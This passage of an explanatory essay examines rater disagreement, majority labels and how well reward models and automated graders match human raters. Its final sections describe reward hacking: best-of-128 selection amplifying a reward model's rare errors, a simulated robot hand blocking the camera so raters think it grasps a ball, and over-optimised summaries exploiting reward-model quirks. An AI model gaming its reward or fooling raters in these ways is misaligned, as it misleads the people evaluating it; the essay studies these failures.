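Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that some raters had labelled at least three times. They took each rater's most frequent answer as the primary label, then tested how close the method could get to the same scores using one label per rater. It closed 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUC between the raw labels and the primary labels, so it removes only part of the effect of slips.

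One reason may be that it assumes all raters slip equally often on comments with similar votes. Raters would contradict themselves at the same 29.1% rate if 58% of them answered at random and the other 42% always gave the same answer. In that case, most raters would have no opinion for the classifier to match, and a 6–4 vote would mean that the raters with firm opinions split about 74–26, not 65–35.

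The researchers also scored a perfect majority predictor on four other tasks. The table gives its accuracy against individual labels, before and after the correction for slips.

| Task | Raw labels | Estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether climate articles are credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating web pages for adult content | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 90.1% | 91.1% |
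| Choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |

People disagree little about word meanings, and the correction removes most of that disagreement, so a model that predicts the majority on this task is filtering out slips. Raters of adult content disagree much more, but they seldom contradict themselves (their slip rate is 5.4%), so nearly all of their disagreement is lasting. It could come from different standards or different readings of the categories.

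The figure for climate articles is less certain because nobody had asked those raters the same question twice. For this task, and for photographs and word meanings, Gordon and colleagues predicted each rater's labels from those of similar raters and counted wrong predictions as slips. This method also counts a person's firm but unusual opinions as slips. On adult content, where they could compare it with asking raters twice, it gave a slip rate of 22.6% instead of 5.4%. Much of the 13.5-point rise for climate articles may therefore come from real disagreement that the method counted as error.

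### Raters who may have no opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many preference labels have no opinion behind them, whereas a slip implies that the rater had an opinion and failed to report it. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also form opinions on the spot, and their answer then depends on which consideration comes to mind first.

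If most raters of an item have no opinion, a majority vote can't reveal what they think. The outcome may depend on the few who have an opinion, or on something irrelevant such as the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as opinions formed on the spot.

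These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are because, as the researchers acknowledge, they selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by content. They assumed nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it is not surprising that they classified all 18 cases with such generic content as non-attitudes. The 44 cases came from 136 inconsistent pairs, out of 683 pairs that the researchers examined. But more than half of the 136 involved different answers to the same prompt, which a rater may have had good reason to score differently.

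In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The averages for two of these pairs show when pooling raters helps:

- Two prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app for security research. About 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average barely moved, from 48.2 to 49.3. Individual changes cancelled out.
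- Two prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. About 24% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. The wording moved many raters in the same direction, so adding more raters would not remove its effect.

The raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts, though. One mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, while the other mentions maximising power output. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

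### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. To measure consistency without relying on repeated questions, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They counted a person as inconsistent if their ratings varied as much within themes as across them.

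However, prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about privacy law at 5 and a request for help stalking a neighbour at 95 is making a sensible distinction, but this measure may count it as inconsistency.

The half of raters with less variation also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. In simulated panels of five, using only this more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues read the difference in scores as evidence that inconsistency makes harm judgments too lenient. It could also mean that the measure separates strict raters from lenient ones. Removing the "inconsistent" half would then exclude people with a different standard, and the verdicts would change because different people were voting.

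Direct repetition would answer the question better, at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. With five raters, each would repeat 100 items, reducing the margin of error to about 8 points for a rater who gives the same label 82% of the time. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

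### Predicting each rater separately

A model can learn how each rater tends to answer, instead of learning one answer per comment. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, built such a model to help the volunteer moderators who enforce rules on Reddit. The model takes a comment and a code for a particular rater, and predicts that rater's label. To predict the majority label, it predicts each rater's label and counts the votes.

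The researchers tested it on two datasets. In one, five people had rated each of about 108,000 social media comments for toxicity. In the other, 34 crowd workers applied a Reddit community's rule against rudeness. In this second dataset, each of the 3,280 training comments had one label, as in a real moderation log, and each of the 200 test comments had ten.

| Dataset | Individual labels | Majority labels |
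|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings | 82% | 87% |
| Reddit rule | 73% | 77% |

The model predicted majority labels better than individual labels in both datasets. In the toxicity data, this is partly because "not toxic" is more common among majority labels than among individual ones. Always answering "not toxic" would match 71% of individual labels and 79% of majority labels. The model improved on that rule by 11 points for individual labels but only 8 for majority labels. In the Reddit data, the published scores imply that the two possible labels were about equally common among both individual and majority labels, so a difference in how common the labels were can't explain the model's four-point advantage on majorities.

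We can't tell from a four-point rise whether majority voting removed raters' slips or outvoted a minority, because either would make the majority label easier to predict. The model could help distinguish the two, since only lasting differences between raters can be predicted from their past labels.

Koshy and colleagues tested whether giving the model the raters' identities helped it predict which comments would divide them. On the toxicity data, it was right 73% of the time when it was told which five people had voted and 70% when it used a random sample of other raters. Since 70% of the comments were not closely divided, always predicting broad agreement would also have scored 70%. On the Reddit data, the model was right 60% of the time with the raters' identities and 62% without them. A human rater who guessed how others would vote also scored 62%.

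The gain from modelling individuals was therefore small on one dataset and absent on the other. The raters may still have had lasting differences. The Reddit model had only about 100 training labels per person, and few of those would concern the kinds of comment on which that person's opinion is unusual. Asking a person the same question again can show that their opinion is firm, even when a model has too little data to predict it.

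### The case for one answer

Gordon and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for a model to predict the spread of opinion, because a platform still has to decide whether a comment stays up or comes down for everyone. If every person's opinion counts equally, the majority's answer leaves the fewest people disagreeing.

Using a single answer for each comment also makes enforcement more consistent. If 70% of moderators would remove a certain kind of comment and one moderator decides each case, two identical comments would be treated differently 42% of the time. If panels of three decided by majority vote, this would fall to 34%. A model that always predicted the majority view would treat both comments the same.

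Six of the eight moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought consistency was desirable. A moderator of ChangeMyView, a community for debating controversial opinions, said people stop taking part if they feel the rules favour one political side. But some moderators also cared about workload and speed, and one was willing to give up some consistency for a more diverse team.

A site can also use predictions of the majority without letting a model make the decisions. Koshy and colleagues simulated a system that asks for a second opinion when a moderator's decision differs from the predicted majority, and for a third if the first two people disagree. On the toxicity data, sending roughly 30% of comments to these panels produced decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On the Reddit data, reaching that consistency required sending about 60%.

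### The case against majority labels

Critics object that majority labels hide who disagrees and why. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls efforts to minimise disagreement and fix datasets a "gross oversimplification". It argues that disagreement can come from the rater, the data or the context, and that evaluation should account for all three. On this view, a high score against majority labels measures how closely a model matches the largest group of raters.

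For example, suppose 30% of a site's users belong to a minority, and one comment in ten mocks them in a way that they find toxic and other users don't. Everyone agrees about the remaining comments. A classifier that always predicts the majority label matches 97% of individual labels, because 30% of users disagree with it on 10% of comments. But it is wrong for every member of the minority on the comments that mock them.

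Scoring against individuals doesn't solve the problem. Gordon and colleagues warn that satisfying the largest group is still the easiest way to improve a score under their method, because that group supplies the most labels. They argue that the method at least makes the disagreement visible, and they suggest giving more weight to under-represented groups or letting the people affected decide how to weigh opinions.

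A site that needs one answer for everyone therefore doesn't have to use the majority's. It could remove a comment when 30% of people find it toxic, if it considers leaving up an abusive comment worse than removing a harmless one. A vote can't decide this because, as in the Pell Grant example, it doesn't record how much each person has at stake. A site that does use the majority's answer can still measure how often each group agrees with it. In the toxicity example, the classifier would match the minority's labels on 90% of all comments but on none of the comments that mock the minority.

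## Reward models and the claim that they judge better than people

A reward model applies one standard to everyone, as a website does when it moderates by majority label. Developers train chatbots to earn high scores from the reward model, so those scores affect far more answers than any rater could read. In the two reports that established this method, the reward models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did.

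### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) trained reward models on about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They checked how often their main reward model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with raters on four sets of pairs. Both summaries in a pair came from the same language model, so the reward model couldn't score well just by picking out the summary from the better language model.

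| Source of the summaries | Two raters agree | Reward model matches a rater | Panel of other raters matches a rater | Possible ceiling for predicting a rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, Reddit posts | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.4% | 68.6–80.5% |
| Larger model, Reddit posts | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 70.8–82.2% |
| Model trained on human feedback, Reddit posts | 60.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% | 60.4–72.8% |
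| Larger model, news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% | 66.9–79.1% |

All of these figures measure accuracy at predicting one rater. The ceilings come from the formula given earlier, and each panel had at least three members besides the rater it was predicting. The reward model did slightly better than a second rater on two sets and slightly worse on the other two, but chance could explain all four differences.

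In the first row, a panel predicted a rater's choice 74.4% of the time, so the ceiling can't be much lower than that. This means a better reward model could have gained between about 4 and 10 points. The upper end is more likely because 74.4% is also how often a rater would match the majority of three others if all pairs were equally hard. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a rater would match the majority 68.6% of the time. However, the measurement has a standard error of two points, and some panels had more than three members.

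The reward model also matched the panel's choice on 72.5% of these pairs, while a rater matched it on 74.4%. The model was therefore slightly worse than a person at predicting several raters, though slightly better at predicting one, and both differences are within the range of chance. The model's 72.5% is almost four points higher than the 68.6% agreement between two raters, but only because the first figure measures agreement with a panel and the second measures agreement with a single rater.

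Stiennon and colleagues judged some pairs of summaries themselves. A single rater matched a researcher 77.7% of the time, the reward model 78.0% and a panel 84.4%, but two researchers agreed only about 73% of the time. The panel therefore predicted a researcher's choice better than another researcher did. We would expect this if everyone applied roughly the same standard with some slips. The researchers had trained the raters to follow the researchers' standard and dismissed those who did worst. The researchers' choices are also opinions about which summary is better, so they are not an external criterion.

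### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model was trained on every pair within each ranking.

The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test the reward models, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the left-out group.

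The models' 72.4% accuracy is almost identical to the raters' 72.6% agreement with each other, but this doesn't show that the models had reached a human limit. When raters agree 72.6% of the time, the highest possible accuracy for predicting a single rater's choices can be anywhere from 72.6% to 83.6%. The models may therefore have had up to 11 points left to gain, and up to about 14 on the left-out group.

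The drop to 69.6% suggests that some of what the models learned was specific to their own raters. The models were probably about three points less accurate than another rater at predicting the choices of people outside the training groups. This assumes that the left-out raters agreed with each other about as often as the whole team did. OpenAI also hired a separate set of raters who produced no training data and who agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 69.6%, because the two describe different people.

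Similar figures for today's commercial reward models are scarce. Lambert notes that very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. TASTE provides a recent example with several votes per pair. Its small network, trained on designers' votes, scored about two points below a single designer in a fair comparison.

### Removing disputed pairs

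A developer can raise a reward model's score without changing the model, by testing it only on pairs of answers where raters largely agree. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the same answer on half the pairs and 60% do on the other half. The table shows the effect of removing the second half.

| Pairs in the test | Two raters agree | A perfect predictor matches a rater |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.3% | 77.5% |
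| Clear pairs only | 90.5% | 95.0% |

Filtering raises both figures, and the best possible lead over a second rater falls from about six points to 4.5. Filtering the test but keeping the old human baseline would exaggerate a model's lead. A perfect predictor would appear to beat people by almost 24 points, and even a model only as good as another rater would score 90.5% and appear to beat them by 19.

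Raters recorded their confidence in each choice, and Stiennon and colleagues used only the more confident labels to choose between reward models. For each rater, the researchers set a confidence threshold above which they expected the rater to agree with them 80% of the time. Agreement between raters and researchers on the whole training set was about 73%, so a reward model's score on the filtered labels should be compared with a higher human baseline than that. The baseline also depends on the rater and the pair, since agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

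When Stiennon and colleagues left low-confidence labels out of the training data, their reward models became less accurate. Leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't help either. A hesitant choice is probably still right more often than wrong, so it adds a little information.

### Three claims of human-level judgment

Each of the following claims compares a model with human raters:

- Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward model generally agrees with raters as much as other raters do.
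- OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test chatbots on health questions. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, its automated grader agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other.
- *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reports that GPT-4 agrees with raters as well as they agree with each other, or better.

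| Claim about | Target | Human scored on the same target? | Human's own vote counted? | External criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation reward model | One rater, and a panel | Yes, on both | No | No |
| HealthBench grader | One doctor | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 choosing between texts | One rater, and a majority | Only for one rater | No | No |

All three claims come with a fair comparison of how well models and people predict one rater's preferences, which many studies lack. None of these comparisons tests whether the model or the person is right.

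#### The HealthBench grader

HealthBench has criteria written by doctors, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades whether each answer meets each criterion. To validate the model's grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 grades from doctors on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. Most cases had two grades from doctors.

The doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of their grades. Two doctors agree on about 78%. Because accuracy is so uninformative here, HealthBench uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". For each label, F1 is 2a / (2a + d), where a is the share of cases in which both graders give that label and d is the share in which they disagree.

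A grader that always answers "met" gets a macro F1 of about 0.44, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the calculation on a sample of 3,000 cases, comparing GPT-4.1 with every individual doctor's grade, and got 0.707. The score therefore measures how well GPT-4.1 matches a single doctor's grade.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how a second doctor would score. If two doctors disagree on 22% of cases, both say "met" on about 66% and both say "not met" on about 12%. This gives F1 values of about 0.86 and 0.52, which average 0.69. The estimate supports the claim that GPT-4.1 predicts a doctor's judgment about as well as another doctor does, but it is too rough to show which is better.

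The evidence doesn't show that the grader's medical judgment is sound. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) quotes an assessment that such grading "remains far from solved", though it still used GPT-4.1, HealthBench's recommended grader.

The doctors' disagreement also doesn't seem to come from random mistakes. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Removing the votes of seven doctors with unusual grading patterns reduced the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question was ambiguous or left out necessary information, but didn't change when the medical evidence was uncertain.

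If doctors disagree because they fill in missing facts differently, predicting their most common guess doesn't correct an error, because that guess could be wrong for the patient who asked. However, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Neither the doctor nor the criterion explains 81.8% of the variation in grades. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this share to noise in doctors' judgments, but some of it must come from real differences between answers, since some answers meet a criterion and others don't. Doctors disagree on 22% of cases, which implies that differences between doctors grading the same case make up about 60% of all the variation. To find out how much of this comes from slips, OpenAI would have to ask doctors to grade the same cases twice.

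#### A doctor's own vote

The human baseline would look different if HealthBench had combined the doctors' grades into one correct label. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 79 HealthBench consultations adapted for Japan. Two doctors independently graded the same answers and agreed 75.6% of the time. A group that included doctors then settled the disagreements to produce final labels for testing automated graders.

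If the group kept every label that the two doctors agreed on, it sided with one of them in each disagreement, so on average each doctor matches the final label 75.6% + 24.4% / 2 = 87.8% of the time. But their own grades helped decide those labels. If the group acted like an independent third doctor, and all criteria were equally hard, a new doctor would match the final labels only about 82% of the time. An automated grader didn't help decide the labels either, so 82% is the fairer comparison. A grader that scored 84% would match the labels less often than the two doctors, but slightly more often than a new doctor would.

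#### GPT-4 and a jury of models

In the study of GPT-4, raters read two texts and chose the one that better fit a given outcome. Fleiss' kappa was 0.170 between raters, 0.219 between GPT-4 and a rater, and 0.192 between GPT-4 and the raters' majority. If both choices were equally common, these values correspond to agreement rates of 58.5%, 61.0% and 59.6%.

GPT-4 was therefore 2.5 points better than another rater at predicting one person. The ceiling for that task could be as high as 70.6%. The study doesn't compare a single rater with the majority, but if the majority came from three raters and all pairs were equally hard, another rater would reach a kappa of about 0.24, higher than GPT-4's 0.192. Majorities are normally easier to predict than individuals, so it is strange that GPT-4 scored lower on them, but differences this small may be due to chance.

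Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a medical study in which a measure of reliability was 0.47 between a jury of language models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. The jury pools several models' judgments, while the human figure is for single clinicians. If we treat the measure as a correlation, averaging two clinicians' scores would raise their agreement with a third from 0.43 to about 0.51. The models may have been ahead only because the study averaged their scores and not the clinicians'.

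### The case for a reward model

These comparisons don't rule out that a reward model can judge better than the people who trained it. If raters want the same things from a summary but sometimes make mistakes, a model that learned their shared standard could do better by applying it more consistently, as the models of Goldberg's clinicians did.

Some evidence from the summarisation project supports this. In the training data, the most common choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater. A reward model trained on single labels can get some of the same benefit. The 2020 model did not yet predict raters better than a single rater did, but it improved by about 1.1 points each time the researchers doubled the training data, and by about 1.8 points each time they doubled the model's size. If the trend with size had continued, a model four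 times as large would have predicted a rater about as well as a panel did. Developers can now start from much more capable language models, so a current reward model could plausibly predict raters better than another rater does.

Automated graders can also be more consistent than doctors. Hisada and colleagues' grader changed about 7% of its verdicts when run again, while two doctors disagreed with each other on 24%. As with AlpacaEval's variance figures, the comparison favours the grader, because the doctors' figure includes lasting differences between people.

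Whether consistency brings a model closer to the truth depends on whether the raters tend to make the same errors. Liu and colleagues call their assumption that labels are right on average "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The ox's weight didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the overestimates and underestimates happened to nearly cancel out.

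The average of preference labels shows only what share of people prefer an answer, and most people may be wrong. If everyone had been misled by the ox's thick coat and guessed 200 pounds too high, the average would also have been 200 pounds too high.

### Random errors and predictable errors

Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels. For example, a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits when its training data contains twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, an image's correct digit receives 3 of every 21 labels on average and each wrong digit receives 2, so the correct digit is still the most common label. Some people who are optimistic about AI safety therefore expect raters' mistakes to make a reward model only slightly worse.

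Critics reply that many human mistakes are predictable. If most raters mistook a 4 with a closed top for a 9, the network would learn to label such 4s as 9s, and more labels would make it more confident. Similarly, if raters trust answers that sound confident, a reward model that scores false but confident answers highly will predict their ratings better than one that checks the facts.

A model could learn to judge answers as a person would, or to predict what a person will say about them. The two usually give the same result, so testing on ordinary pairs doesn't show which one the model learned. The results differ when something influences the rater without making the answer better. Suppose a photograph of a car contains a note offering the rater $100 to label it an apple. A model that judges the picture would output "car", but one that predicts the rater's label might output "apple".

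In the summarisation project, the reward model exaggerated raters' regular preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other raters to choose between the original and edited versions. When the edit lengthened the summary, raters and the reward model both chose the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit shortened it, raters chose the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%.

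The human figures alone don't prove that raters were biased, because edits that add missing information may be better than edits that remove words. But the model did as well as raters when the better summary was the longer one, and ten points worse when it was the shorter one. Averaged over all edits, the model scored 83.7% and raters 85.6%, which obscures most of this difference.

A grader can also apply a bad criterion consistently. Some of HealthBench's criteria assume the medicines, guidelines and emergency services of a particular country. Hisada and colleagues compared criteria that a language model had only translated into Japanese with criteria that doctors had adapted for Japan. Where the wording differed, the grader changed 17.7% of its verdicts, compared with 7% when it repeated the same grading. For example, a rule about the ingredients of a foreign cough syrup could penalise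 an accurate statement about the Japanese product. The overall ranking of chatbots stayed similar, so nobody would have noticed these errors from the ranking alone.

### Training a chatbot to score highly

A rare error may hardly affect a reward model's accuracy but still do a lot of damage when a developer trains against the model. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is bad because it contains an invented but convincing reference, and that the reward model gives these answers the highest scores but ranks all others correctly. In a random pair of answers, exactly one contains an invented reference about 2% of the time, so the model chooses the better answer in about 98% of pairs.

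Now suppose a developer generates 128 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 128 contains an invented reference is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%. So 72% of the answers the reward model selects are bad, even though it is wrong on only 2% of random pairs. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

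If the references also fool the raters, the result is worse, because the reward model would match their choices on all of these pairs. Neither its accuracy on new labels nor a survey of what raters think of the chatbot would reveal the problem. Something like this happened in an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was trained on human comparisons to grasp a ball. It learned to position itself between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the raters as if it was grasping the ball.

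Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when training pushes scores very high. They trained a series of models to maximise the following quantity:

r − β × log(π / π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary, π is the probability that the model in training gives that summary, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The second term penalizes the model in training for moving away from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. The researchers varied β and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with ones people had written.

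With a large penalty, training improved the summaries. With smaller penalties, the reward model predicted further improvement, but raters liked the summaries less and less. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with lower human ratings. The summaries from the most extreme model were long and badly written, with odd phrases such as "pls halp".

This experiment shows that training can exploit a reward model's errors, but the raters mostly didn't share these errors and could see that the summaries were bad. The reward model, an early version with 1.3 billion parameters, had learned their preferences imperfectly. A later model of the same size had similar quirks. It usually scored a human-written summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model usually didn't.

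Developers can limit this kind of failure by keeping the penalty large, stopping training early, or collecting new comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers and retraining the reward model. New labels correct mistakes that raters notice, but if raters share a mistake, the new labels add more examples of it. The penalty makes very unusual answers less likely, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and a chatbot can become more flattering or more confident without its text looking unusual.

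Finding mistakes that raters share requires a test that doesn't depend on their preferences. One such test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to these questions about twice as often as GPT-3, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. So training on raters' preferences, despite their flaws, mostly made the model's answers to these questions more truthful.

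That test compares two chatbots, not a reward model with a person. To compare a reward model with people, a developer could give the model and several raters the same pairs of answers, one true and one false, and count how often each chooses the true one.
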